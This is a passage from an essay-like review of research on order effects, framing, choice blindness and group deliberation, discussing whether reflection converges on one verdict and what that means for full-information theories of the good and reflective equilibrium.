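Studies of how people learn causes have also found primacy in some experiments and recency in others. In the usual design, as *Learning about causal relations that change over time* describes it, a possible cause seems to produce an effect during the first half of the trials and to prevent it during the second half, or the reverse. The overall relation is zero, so any lean in the final judgement is an order effect. Marsh and Ahn (2006), in *Order effects in contingency learning*, attribute the conflicting results to the complexity of the tasks, which is also one of Hogarth and Einhorn's factors. Order can affect language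 models too. In *On Psychology of AI* (2025), three language models rated some candidates differently when the same adjectives came in a different order.

The model also takes the starting belief as given, but earlier experience may already have shaped it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy in each task. Participants who ended one task believing the system 10 points more accurate began the next believing it 3 to 4 points more accurate, even though it was a different kind of task. Within each task they updated in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, and such slow updating makes the starting belief matter for longer.

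Recency effects can occur without the contrast effect. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2014) models a person who averages someone else's probabilities with their own, then pulls the result back towards their original opinion. The person ignores any opinion that is identical to their own or has no overlap with it. If someone at 0.5 gives both opinions equal weight when averaging, hearing 0.9 and then 0.1 moves them to about 0.48, while the reverse order moves them to about 0.52. So a person can resist distant opinions and still be influenced slightly more by the last speaker. In this model, the size of the last speaker's advantage depends on how much weight the person gives their own view, which an informer would have to guess.

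### Questions and dilemmas in sequence

Asking someone a question can change their answer to the next one, even if they learn nothing in between except their own reply. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans who were asked first about Bill Clinton said he was honest and trustworthy, and 68% of those asked first about Al Gore said Gore was. When each question came second, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, so the gap between them shrank from 18 points to 3.

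Standard probability theory has trouble with this. Conditionalization gives the same result in either order, so, as *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) explains, a model has to add something before order can matter. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, turned to quantum probability, the mathematics that physicists developed for measurements whose order matters. They tested a prediction called the QQ equality. For any two yes-or-no questions A and B, the share of people who give the same answer to both should not depend on the order:

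P(yes to A, then yes to B) + P(no to A, then no to B) = P(yes to B, then yes to A) + P(no to B, then no to A)

In the Clinton and Gore poll, about 78% of those who gave an opinion on both men gave the same answer for each, whichever man they were asked about first. Wang and colleagues found that the share of people giving matching answers to two questions also changed little with question order across 70 national surveys in the United States.

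The derivation is short. The theory represents a person's state of mind as a vector, and a "yes" as a projection, an operation that keeps only the part of the vector lying in a certain subspace. Answering a question changes the vector, so a second answer starts from a different place. Write A and B for the two "yes" projections. Then 1 − A and 1 − B are the "no" projections, and the probability of matching answers when A comes first depends on

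ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The equality therefore holds for any questions and has no adjustable parameters, which makes it a demanding test.

Passing the test is not strong evidence that judgement is quantum in any deeper sense. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018), in *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*, showed that ordinary probability can satisfy the equality too. Suppose that a fixed share of respondents repeat their first answer to the second question, and everyone else gives the answer they would have given anyway. The same share of disagreeing pairs then become matching ones whichever question comes first, so the total of matching answers stays the same. This explanation fits the poll well. If two respondents in five repeat themselves, Clinton should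 rise from 50% when asked about first to about 57% when asked about second, and Gore should fall from 68% to about 61%.

Many effects of question order are much smaller. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* reports an experiment in which about 1,350 people rated their exposure to a risk and their susceptibility to it. Average susceptibility was 3.47 when those questions came first and 3.26 when they came after the exposure questions. Order accounted for 0.8% of the variation in susceptibility ratings and had no reliable effect on the exposure ratings. It did change how strongly exposure predicted susceptibility, with a coefficient of 0.19 when susceptibility came first and 0.33 when exposure did, which suggests that people used their first answers to form their second ones.

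Effects are larger in moral dilemmas and mostly run in one direction. In the best-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people approve of the switch and disapprove of the push. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of Wording and Framing Effects on Moral Intuitions*, found that approval of an action depended on which other dilemmas participants had judged before it. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, gave people a series of trolley cases ordered from most to least acceptable or the reverse. Participants who judged the push first were considerably harsher about the switch, but judging the switch first did little to make people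 more favourable to the push.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer Effects between Moral Dilemmas*, explained the asymmetry by what each case draws attention to. The push case draws attention to the causal chain from the act to a man's death, and people can find the same chain in the switch case once they look for it. The switch case draws attention to the rescue of the five. This view does not transfer to the push case, because there the victim's death is what saves the five.

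If that is right, an informer could lower someone's approval of the switch by presenting the push first, but could not raise their approval of the push by presenting the switch first. This asymmetry also makes the effect harder to classify as an error. A person who condemns the switch after seeing the push might have noticed a morally relevant similarity they would otherwise have missed, or might have given too much weight to one shared feature because it was fresh in their mind. If they saw both results, they would know that the order had mattered, but they would still have to decide which answer to keep.

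### The same facts in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both groups were offered the same programmes, each of which would save 200 people on average, but 72% of the first group chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the second.

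The 50-point difference implies that at least half of those asked would have chosen the certain option under one wording and the gamble under the other. If both wordings are admissible, the range of reflective verdicts for each of these people contains two verdicts. The true share could be larger, because some people might have switched in the opposite direction, which would reduce the difference.

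The effect has replicated, though usually at a smaller size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people. Measured by d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the effect was about 1.1 in Tversky and Kahneman's study and about 0.6 in the replications. On an evenly balanced choice, a d of 0.6 would move about 24 people in every hundred to the other option.

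Findings on framing remain solid, while many findings on priming, which once seemed related, have failed to replicate. Priming is the idea that incidental features of a situation shift people's judgements without their noticing. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, recalls claims that holding hot coffee, sitting at a dirty desk or seeing a picture of dollar bills would change how people think, including about morality. An informer can therefore influence people's conclusions through the choice of words, but probably very little by changing their surroundings.

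Knobe concludes that framing effects show people to have several stable intuitions that contradict one another, rather than unstable judgements. He reports having three about the disease problem: that the certain option is right in the first version, that the gamble is right in the second, and that the right answer must be the same in both. Knowing that the three conflict does not make any of them go away, much as a visual illusion persists after the viewer has measured the lines. If Knobe is right, a person who sees both versions learns that one of their intuitions must be wrong, but not which, so they still have to choose between the certain option and the gamble.

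In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) reanalysed earlier experiments and estimated that, on average, about 80% of participants would have made the same moral judgement under either frame. She argued that this share is too high for framing alone to discredit moral intuitions. *Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants, on how moral judgements differ when the same outcome is described positively or negatively. In experiments that gave different people different descriptions, the average effect size was d = 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias.

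### Why nobody can simply use the neutral wording

An informer cannot describe the disease problem without framing it. A sentence about the certain option has to mention the people who live, the people who die, or both. Mentioning both ("200 will be saved and 400 will die") is fairer and may weaken the effect, but one number still comes first. The informer has also chosen to count lives instead of years of life or the proportion of the population, and to start from 600 deaths, though other descriptions would be equally true. An informer can show several wordings and point out that they describe the same outcomes, but Knobe's three intuitions suggest that this exposes the conflict and leaves the listener to resolve it.

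Researchers disagree about whether the two versions convey the same information. McKenzie and Nelson (2003), in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*, found that people tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full and "half full" if it used to be empty, and that listeners infer the glass's earlier state from the wording. On this view, the wording carries information, and someone who responds to it may be making a sensible inference about what the speaker knows or recommends. A doctor who says that 90% of patients survive an operation sounds more encouraging than one who says that 10% die, and in ordinary conversation the patient has good reason to take the encouragement as part of the message.

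David Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, questioned whether the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. Many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If they also read "400 people will die" as "at least 400", the certain option really is better in the first version than in the second. When Mandel wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the framing effect disappeared. But Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016), in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, removed the ambiguity and still found the effect. Ambiguity probably explains part of the effect in some experiments, but not all of it.

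Whether framing effects are errors or reasonable inferences about the speaker matters less for reflective verdicts than for human rationality, because either way the verdict depends on a choice of wording that the facts about the disease do not settle. If every framing effect is a reasonable inference, it relies on the assumption that the speaker chose the words in the ordinary way. An informer who chooses "saved" because it will produce a particular answer breaks that assumption, and the listener ends up with a false belief about what the informer thinks, even though every statement was true. If framing effects are instead errors, the informer can exploit them directly.

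### Which judgements change

The average effects suggest that a single change of wording or order leaves most people's judgements where they were. This gives some support to the idea that a person has one reflective verdict on most questions, but the effects differ greatly between questions. Suppose people's attitudes to an action follow a bell curve, and they approve if their attitude is above some threshold. A change of wording shifts the whole curve slightly, so only people near the threshold change their answer.

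With McDonald and colleagues' corrected d of 0.22, an action that 50% of people approve of under one description would get about 41% approval under the less favourable one. Approval of 90% would fall to about 86%, and 99% to about 98%. With the uncorrected d of 0.50, the figures would be 31%, 78% and 97%. The same shift in attitude can therefore change nine answers in a hundred on one question and one in a hundred on another. Wording is unlikely to stop anyone condemning murder for fun. It had such a large effect in the disease problem partly because the two programmes have the same expected result, so people have little other reason to prefer either.

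The bell curve describes differences between people, but the same reasoning applies to one person. Someone far from the point of indecision will reach the same conclusion by many routes, while a small push can decide the answer of someone near it. People tend to be undecided on the questions they would most want a reflective verdict to settle, such as whether an alien form of life has moral value, and those are the questions where order and wording can most easily decide the answer.

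## Do longer thought, expertise or discussion remove these effects?

Most people in these experiments read about a case for the first time and answered within minutes. Reflective verdicts come after far more thought, so someone who relies on them could accept all of these findings and still deny that they matter. Philosophers call this reply the reflection defence. They developed it to protect their practice of testing theories against people's judgements about imagined cases.

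### The case for the reflection defence

Kneer, Colaço and colleagues reconstruct the defence from the writings of several philosophers in *On Second Thought* (2021). On this view, only judgements that result from careful reflection count as evidence for a theory. The experiments recorded quick judgements, so their results do not undermine the method. Antti Kauppinen distinguishes surface intuitions from the robust ones that competent users of a concept would have in suitable conditions. Kirk Ludwig explains that first answers go wrong because a concept such as justification connects with many others, and people need time to trace the connections and set aside whatever is confusing about the example.

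Some errors disappear when people slow down. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? Most people say 100 minutes, but working it through gives 5. Kneer and colleagues also cite experiments in which requiring people to list reasons for and against each answer made them less overconfident. Some order effects, such as letting a later impression replace an earlier one, look like errors of this sort, and more time gives people more chances to notice them.

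If that is right, order and framing effects should be smaller among people who know the cases well, and smaller still when those people stop to think.

### Philosophers and the trolley

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. People in each group judged pairs of cases in one order or the other. The cases covered trolley problems, causing a harm versus failing to prevent it, and moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills somebody is more to blame than one who gets home safely. The order effects were about the same size in every group.

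Order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. After judging the cases, they answered a question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would justify approving of the switch while condemning the push. Schwitzgebel reports in the blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of the philosophers who judged the switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who judged the push first. When the order of the moral luck cases encouraged the same answer as the order of the trolley cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among those with a doctorate and a background in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. Every philosopher had seen every case by then, so the two groups differed only in the order.

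*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a second study, designed to give expertise and reflection the best chance of removing these effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions and descriptions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about 98 seconds on the first trolley case, twice as long as the others.

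The effects remained. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated the switch version of the trolley problem 3.2 on average when they judged it first and 4.2 when they judged it second. The average therefore moved from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side. On problems like Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of other academics. Participants who had been encouraged to reflect were less likely to rate the two trolley cases alike, but order affected their ratings about as much as everyone else's.

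Order effects were also no smaller among the roughly three quarters of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, or among the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion about it before the study. Among philosophers specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases alike when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but with so many subgroups to compare, the difference could be chance.

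The second study did not reproduce the effect on principles. Philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect at almost the same rate in both orders, 59% and 62%. But only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few to tell whether the first result was a fluke. There is therefore much better evidence that order affects philosophers' judgements of cases than that it affects their principles. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the findings about cases.

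Neither study tested long reflection directly. The instructions to reflect added less than a minute to the time people spent on a case. The evidence about years of thought rests on philosophers' reports about themselves, and someone can be sure that turning the trolley is permissible without being sure whether to rate it a 3 or a 4. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their own result. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work helped make the trolley problem famous, to treat the two cases alike when they are presented in one order and differently when they are presented in the other.

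In 1985 Thomson held that a bystander may turn the trolley. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008) she argued that he may not, using a new case in which the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. Ezio Di Nucci, in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, reported an experiment in which people who read the self-sacrifice case first no longer thought that the bystander in the original case may turn the trolley. Thomson may have discovered something about the original case, or she may have gone through a slow order effect, and we can't tell which from her change of mind alone.

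Michael Otsuka has wondered whether the order of cases influenced the judgments of moral philosophers as a field. In another of Thomson's cases, the side track loops back towards the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because it hits the one man. Most moral philosophers have thought this permissible. Otsuka suggested that they might have judged otherwise if they had first met a looping case alongside the push. When he taught the cases to undergraduates in that order, most of those who gave an opinion thought the killing wrong in both. In a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relation between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they defended.

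### Finding reasons for an answer

Longer thought might change people's answers without reducing order effects. Kneer and colleagues tested whether it changes them in five online experiments with about 1,800 people. They used well-known cases on which most philosophers agree and other people often don't. In one, Wanda reads the right time from a station clock that has been broken for days and happens to be correct. Most philosophers deny that she knows the time. In another, a man has learned at school that Gödel proved a famous theorem, which Gödel had in fact stolen from his friend Schmidt. Participants said which of the two the man was talking about when he used the name "Gödel". This case tests the same theories of reference that divide the two askers about miasma.

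Kneer and colleagues tried to make people think harder by imposing a delay of 40 to 60 seconds, promising double pay for the right answer, warning people that they would have to explain their answers, or setting them a mathematical puzzle first. Only two of 18 comparisons with the ordinary conditions showed any sign of a difference. Both came from one experiment on the broken clock, where people moved further from the philosophers' answer, and only the effect of extra pay was statistically clear on its own. People who chose to take longer gave much the same answers as those who were quick, and people who said they enjoyed analytical thinking gave much the same answers as others.

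These experiments could have missed small effects. They also compared different groups of people, so the totals would not change if equal numbers of people switched in each direction. And they tested whether thinking changes answers, not whether it reduces the effect of order. Kneer and colleagues cite earlier studies of the effect of order, in which people inclined to analytical thinking, or good at it, were no less sensitive to the order of cases.

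Kauppinen wants more than a minute's thought. He has in mind a conversation in which a philosopher varies the examples, draws out implications and offers other interpretations. Kneer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, but they object to relying on it for two reasons. First, philosophers seldom have such conversations themselves when they judge a case. This is a good reply to philosophers defending their own habits, but it has less force against an account of reflective verdicts, which can require any amount of conversation. Second, a defender must not define reflection as whatever removes all bias. This objection applies equally to reflective verdicts, because such a definition would mean choosing the admissible paths by their results.

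Kneer and colleagues suggest that longer thought changes an answer mainly when the answer is wrong by the person's own standards, as in the widget problem, and that people otherwise use the extra time to find reasons for what they already think. A person who condemns the switch after seeing the push could then think about it for an hour and only get better at defending the same view.

People can even give reasons for views they never held. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 volunteers a paper survey on moral questions. They then used a concealed trick with the pages to reverse the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place, so that someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of the volunteers failed to notice at least one reversal,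 and many argued coherently for the position they had rejected moments earlier. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Some participants may have noticed and been too polite to object, and the study could not show whether anyone kept the new opinion. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) followed people for longer in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers, and a week later their attitudes were still closer to the false ones. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for the altered answer. Giving reasons therefore helped to entrench an answer that a trick had produced, whereas under the reflection defence, it should correct a mistaken answer. Few accounts would allow deception as a path, but the result means that a person's fluent defence of a verdict is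 weak evidence that they would have reached the same verdict by another route.

### Talking it over

People are much better at finding fault with arguments they think are someone else's. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) describes a study in which Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tried to trick people into thinking that one of their own arguments came from another person. More than half of those who were fooled rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was invalid.

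Ambardekar uses this study against the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who argues from the psychological evidence that reflection mostly leaves beliefs as they were or makes people more confident in them. Ambardekar grants this about people thinking alone, for the sake of argument. But he argues that in a discussion, other people raise objections that we don't raise against ourselves, and disagreement gives each person a reason to look at the evidence again. He cites a report by the journalist David McRaney that 83% of people working alone miss at least one of three trick questions like the one about widgets, while nobody in groups of three or more does.

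When a question has an answer that anyone can check, one member who sees the solution can convince the rest of the group. Path dependence then disappears because everyone arrives at the truth. For moral questions, which cannot be checked this way, Ambardekar appeals to history. After decades of debates, pamphlets and public meetings, the British Parliament and public came to see slavery as evil. He acknowledges that vigorous debate in the United States did not produce the same agreement and that the dispute led to civil war. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of discussion, but it also does not suggest that discussion brings everyone to the same conclusion.

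Ambardekar claims only that social reflection does better than solitary reflection under certain conditions, such as a moderate range of opinion in the group. He notes that discussion among like-minded people tends to make their views more extreme, which psychologists call group polarization. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, 2007) reports this effect in about sixty residents of two Colorado cities, who discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. The groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, those from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative, and views within the groups became more uniform.

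Deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, try to avoid this result. Organizers recruit a random sample of the public and send everyone the same briefing booklet, with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers from different sides have checked the booklet for balance. Participants talk in mixed small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts. They answer the same questionnaire before and after. In September 2019, an event called America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss five issues, including immigration and health care. A control group answered the questions without taking part.

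*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports large changes in policy views, mostly towards the other party. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin and co-authors, 2024) reports that about a year later the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers attribute this to greater engagement with politics, which can last whether or not the new opinions do.

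A weekend of balanced discussion can therefore change considered opinions a great deal, and people's prior opinions poorly predict their reflective verdicts. Comparing small groups helps show whether a different weekend would have changed opinions in the same way. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood and colleagues (2022) define a person's "full-consideration" attitudes as those they would hold after unlimited information and reflection, which is close to a reflective verdict. They examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls for signs that discussion had pushed people away from these attitudes. They found no routine or strong polarization, and only a faint tendency for members of a group to become more alike. Mixed membership and moderation seem to prevent most of what happened in Colorado. But the groups in any one poll had the same booklet,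 so comparing them shows the effect of the conversation but not of the briefing.

Much larger differences can appear when people have neither a booklet nor firm views. Michael Macy, Sebastian Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, divided 4,581 Americans among separate online "worlds" and asked them about issues not yet associated with either party. In some worlds people answered independently, while in others they could see which party's supporters had so far been more inclined to agree. Seeing this made the two parties' supporters divide much more sharply. Which party took which side depended largely on the first few answers, so a position that Republicans adopted in one world was just as likely to be adopted by Democrats in another.

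Macy and colleagues' participants gave quick answers without hearing any arguments, so the study doesn't test informed opinion. But it does show that a group can reach a clear and apparently principled position that it would have opposed if a few people had spoken in a different order. Someone looking at only one of the experiment's parallel worlds could not have known this.

### The experiment nobody has run

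Nobody seems to have measured whether a person would reach the same verdict after being informed at length along either of two good paths. No experiment can test this directly, because taking one path changes the person before they start the other. An experimenter can instead compare similar people who take different paths, and deliberative polls already have most of what that comparison would need.

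Two teams could independently write booklets on the same questions, each choosing its own facts, examples and order. Advocates on every side would have to accept both booklets as fair. The organizers would then randomly assign participants to one of the booklets and give them several weeks to read it, discuss it and consult experts. A third group would use the first booklet with different moderators, to show how far apart two groups end up when their briefing is the same. At least one question should have an answer that the organizers can check, and at least one should be a moral question on which people are closely divided.

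Detecting a gap of ten percentage points near an even split would take about 385 people per booklet, and a gap of five points about 1,560. Both numbers should be higher in practice, because people who talk to one another do not form their opinions independently. As with the disease problem, even a clear gap between the two groups would show only the minimum share of people whose answer depends on the version they saw. If half of each group answered yes, the share whose answer depended on the booklet could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

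The organizers would learn more by swapping the booklets. If the two groups agreed once everyone had read both, the gap would have come from what each booklet left out, and longer instruction could close it. If the gap remained, the order of instruction would have mattered even after both groups had studied the same information for weeks. The organizers could then show participants the results and let them reconsider. Aaron Maltais suggested a similar step for philosophers in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. Schwitzgebel replied that knowing about order effects might well shrink them, but might also enlarge them by making people try harder to be consistent. He added that even if the answers became stable, it might be for the wrong reasons.

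## Is there one verdict that a fully informed person would reach?

A trial with two booklets could show whether several weeks of good instruction lead similar people to the same answer, but not what answer anyone would reach after learning everything. Yet several theories of ethics define what is good or right by that final answer, so they work only if it exists.

Disagreement between paths is a worse problem for theories that define the good as whatever a fully informed person would choose than it is for other theories. If two arithmetic courses would leave a pupil with different answers to the same sum, at least one course leads to a mistake, because the right answer does not depend on what the pupil concludes. But when two admissible paths lead to different choices, these theories have no standard outside the paths that would make either choice wrong.

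### Theories that need a single answer

Roderick Firth's ideal observer and Richard Brandt's 1959 formula both rely on all suitable judges agreeing. If two of Brandt's judges preferred different things, neither would be better than the other by his formula.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt turned from an impartial judge to the person whose own good is in question. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when it matters. Brandt wanted only facts and logic to change the person's desires, so he excluded praise, blame, rewards and the prestige of the therapist. Suppose a woman dislikes swimming because her parents told her that the bay was full of sharks. Her dislike is irrational by Brandt's standard if it would fade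 once she had vividly and repeatedly reminded herself that the bay has no sharks.

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), asks what a better-informed version of a person would want for the actual one. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. An idealized Lonnie, who knew everything about his body and circumstances and reasoned without error, would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, even if he did not want a drink himself. For Railton, this is what makes clear liquids good for Lonnie.

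In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of that person would want them to do it. He also argued that when we talk about reasons, we assume that all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. If they would not, there are no reasons of this kind. Past moral arguments, such as those over slavery, gave Smith some hope that fully rational people would agree, but he thought we could find out whether they would only by continuing to argue.

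Brandt's later theory and Railton's theory both require the range R(h, A) to have exactly one member for each person h, which may differ from person to person. Smith's theory requires every person's range to have the same single member.

### Facts have to take some form

David Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, pointed out that nobody can think of a fact without representing it in some form, and that different representations of the same fact arouse different desires. A smoker can take in the risk of lung cancer as a death rate, a chart, a photograph or a story about one patient. Brandt asked for the most vivid representation, but a film shot from the patient's bed and a film shot from the family's chairs may be equally vivid and leave the smoker wanting different things. The disease problem, in which "saved" and "die" describe the same outcome, is a small example of this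 difficulty.

A defender of Brandt might have the person go through every representation of a fact. The smoker would then see both films, which removes some of the arbitrariness, but the list of representations has no end and somebody would still have to order it. The defender could instead choose the representation that best conveys what the fact is like, which for an illness is presumably having the illness. This reply works better for facts about experiences, because a person who has had the disease does not depend on a film-maker's choices. It helps little with facts such as the deaths of 400 people out of 600, which nobody experiences as a whole.

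### One mind and many lives

If experience is the best way to know what a life is like, a fully informed person must have experienced every life they might lead. David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considered two ways of doing this and argued that neither works.

On the first account, a person becomes fully informed by living each possible life in turn and remembering them all. But some lives can only be known from the inside by someone who hasn't lived the others. Suppose a woman is choosing between staying in the village where she was born and becoming a touring musician. To know village life from the inside, she needs to know what it is like for someone who has never wanted to be anywhere else. If she tours first, she will live in the village as a retired musician, and if she lives in the village first, she will tour as someone who has already had a whole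 life at home. Two lives can be lived in two orders and ten lives in 3,628,800, and each order might make her a different judge.

In the second, she forgets each life before starting the next, so her memories of one don't affect how she experiences another. At the end she recovers all the memories and compares the lives. But she has to judge them by someone's standards, and remembering both lives does not settle whether to use the villager's, which gave little weight to fame, or the musician's, which gave little weight to village life. Suddenly remembering several whole lives might also leave her unable to apply any standards.

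One reply is that advisors do not need first-hand knowledge of everything. People make reasonable decisions about careers and marriages using other people's reports and their own imagination, and an advisor like Railton's needs to compare only the options open to the actual person. This reply makes the theory easier to believe, but it gives up the claim to full information. The theorist then has to say how much information is enough, and a musician's reports of life on tour depend on the words the musician chooses. Sobel kept the idea that what is good for people depends on what they care about, and he later defended a view of this kind.

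### Whose judgement it is at the end

Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued that becoming fully informed changes the person who is judging. What people can appreciate depends on their character, which the experiences that inform them also change. A timid man who learns what it is like to enjoy danger has, at least for a while, stopped being timid. If he learns about danger before quiet companionship, he may already be restless when he experiences companionship. No order of experiences is neutral, and Rosati doubted that the fully informed person would have any special authority over the original one.

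Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, gives an extreme case in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He supposes that a being fully informed about the universe would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and imagines such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain its appeal, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Carlsmith could create either this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that he has missed or has become a stranger to him. He also argues that nobody deciding whether to put down a dog would consult the nearest fully informed former dog, and asks what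 makes humans different.

Railton's appeal to an advisor partly answers Rosati. Adults advise children without wanting a child's life for themselves, and they are often right about what would be good for the child. But an adult who has become a monk may advise the same child differently from one who has become a banker. What the advisor wants for the actual person depends on the advisor's values, and therefore on the path that led to them.

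Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) argues that a person could acquire all the relevant information in many orders and ways, and that these theories give no reason to expect the same desires each time. Their supporters therefore have to show that the differences in desires would disappear, find a reason to prefer one way of acquiring the information, or accept that a person may have more than one good.

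### Does reflective equilibrium end in one place?

Reflective equilibrium might seem to avoid these problems, because it starts from what people already think and asks only that their principles and judgements agree. Philosophers discussed the method for decades before Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a precise model of it in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. An agent has a set of commitments and a theory, and revises each in turn to fit the other. According to a summary of the same title by Betz's research group, DebateLab@KIT, the revisions balance three aims: the theory should account for the commitments, the theory should be systematic, and the commitments should stay faithful to the agent's initial ones. In this model the process always stops at a fixed point, where neither the theory nor the commitments need further change. Beisbart and colleagues also found that adjustment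 can improve the agent's commitments, as supporters of the method had claimed.

A process that always stops can still stop in different places. A toy version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose someone considers four cases in which killing one person would save five: the trolley switch, the looping track, the push, and a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for his organs. The person's first reactions, and the answers that three principles give to whether the killing is permissible, are:

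| Case | First reaction | Save the greater number | Never kill to save others | Never kill as a means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loop | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Push | No | Yes | No | No |
| Surgeon | No | Yes | No | No |

Each combination of a principle and a set of judgements gets a score, which is the sum of three parts:

0.5 × the share of current judgements that the principle matches
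0.2 × the simplicity of the principle
0.3 × the share of first reactions that the person has kept

The first two principles have a simplicity of 1, and the third has 0.5 because it has to distinguish means from side effects. The person adopts whichever principle scores highest, then revises any judgement if doing so would raise the score. Because matching the principle counts for more than keeping a first reaction, the person changes every judgement that conflicts with the principle.

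Suppose the person works down the table, finishing their adjustments after each case. The switch and the loop both fit "save the greater number", so the person adopts that principle. Their judgement that pushing is wrong then conflicts with the principle, but the other two judgements outweigh it, and they decide that pushing is permissible. Three judgements now outweigh the one against the surgeon, so they approve of the surgeon too. If the person instead works up the table, they begin with "never kill to save others", change it to "never kill as a means" on reaching the switch, and end up condemning everything except the switch.

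Some order effects disappear when a learner goes back over the whole record, but this one is harder to remove. If the person starts again and considers all four first reactions at once, they reach "never kill as a means", which scores 0.825. But settling on either "save the greater number" or "never kill to save others" would score 0.85. Both of these principles are fixed points, and they disagree about every case. Other weights would give other results, and the method itself does not justify giving simplicity a weight of 0.2.

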